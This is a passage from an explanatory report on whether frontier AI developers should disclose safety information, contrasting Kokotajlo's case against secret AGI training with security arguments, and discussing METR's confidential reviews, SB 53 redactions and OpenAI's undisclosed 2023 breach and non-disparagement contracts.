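Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked at OpenAI, reached a very different conclusion in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can match the best people at every kind of mental work. If a company builds it in secret, only the few safety researchers it trusts can look for mistakes, and most experts who might spot a flaw will not know there is anything to examine. Kokotajlo also feared that a handful of executives or officials could gain enormous power before voters or legislators knew what had happened.

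The two positions overlap more than they seem to. In a 2024 article for Time, Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball asked companies to disclose what their newest models can do, what behaviour they train the models to show, and why they believe the models are safe. They also asked for whistleblower protections. Kokotajlo does not ask companies to publish their weights, so a developer could do all this and still keep its weights in the kind of data centre that Aschenbrenner wants.

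They disagree mainly over how much rivals would learn from such disclosures. Aschenbrenner's side can argue that competitors learn from news of a capability what is possible and where to look, just as a vague hint about PHP was enough for Chainguard to find the flaw in one night. Kokotajlo's side can point to Anthropic's mistaken answer about training pressure, which the company corrected because a few outside reviewers asked about it. A larger group might have found more problems.

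Confidential review gives each side part of what it wants. METR explains in *How we protect confidential information* (2026) that only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and that they refer to it by a codename. This partly addresses the worry about leaks. But METR is one small organisation, and the public has to trust its judgment when a company hides the evidence. Kokotajlo's worry about concentrated power would also remain, since a reviewer can report a danger but cannot make the company stop.

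For now, the strongest case is for treating methods and results differently. Developers have good reason to keep weights, training methods and the details of their defences secret, but much less reason to hide how often a model misbehaved, whether it crossed a warning threshold, or how unsure the company is. Some results will reveal a method, and independent reviewers most need to see those.

### Has a developer's security claim hidden a failing?

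No case involving a frontier AI developer is as clear as Bayer's, in which the chief executive admitted the motive. The closest is Anthropic's August statement, but nobody has shown that Anthropic used a security claim to hide its uncertainty. The dispute over Cathedral's intrusion is still unresolved.

Developers have kept embarrassing facts quiet without claiming that disclosure would be dangerous. In early 2023 a hacker broke into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed the company's technology. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that executives had told employees and the board but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and had no known links to a foreign government, and they had decided that the breach was not a threat to national security.

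OpenAI also used contracts to limit outside criticism, without citing security. Until May 2024, it asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and warned that they could lose their shares if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo refused. The company dropped the practice after journalists reported it, and he kept his shares.

Under SB 53, a company could easily get away with a false security claim. If it skipped a promised test, it could redact the relevant paragraph, cite "cybersecurity" as the reason, and face no routine check. No such case has been proven, but this is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the law is less than a year old and METR has examined the redactions in only a few reports, most of them from one company that volunteered. Developers less willing to invite reviewers may have more to hide, or may just be more worried about leaks.

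Proof could still come from a whistleblower, a lawsuit or an investigation by the Attorney General, but it may have to come soon because SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted text for only five years. By comparison, Colonel Haywood's memorandum took 47 years to become public.
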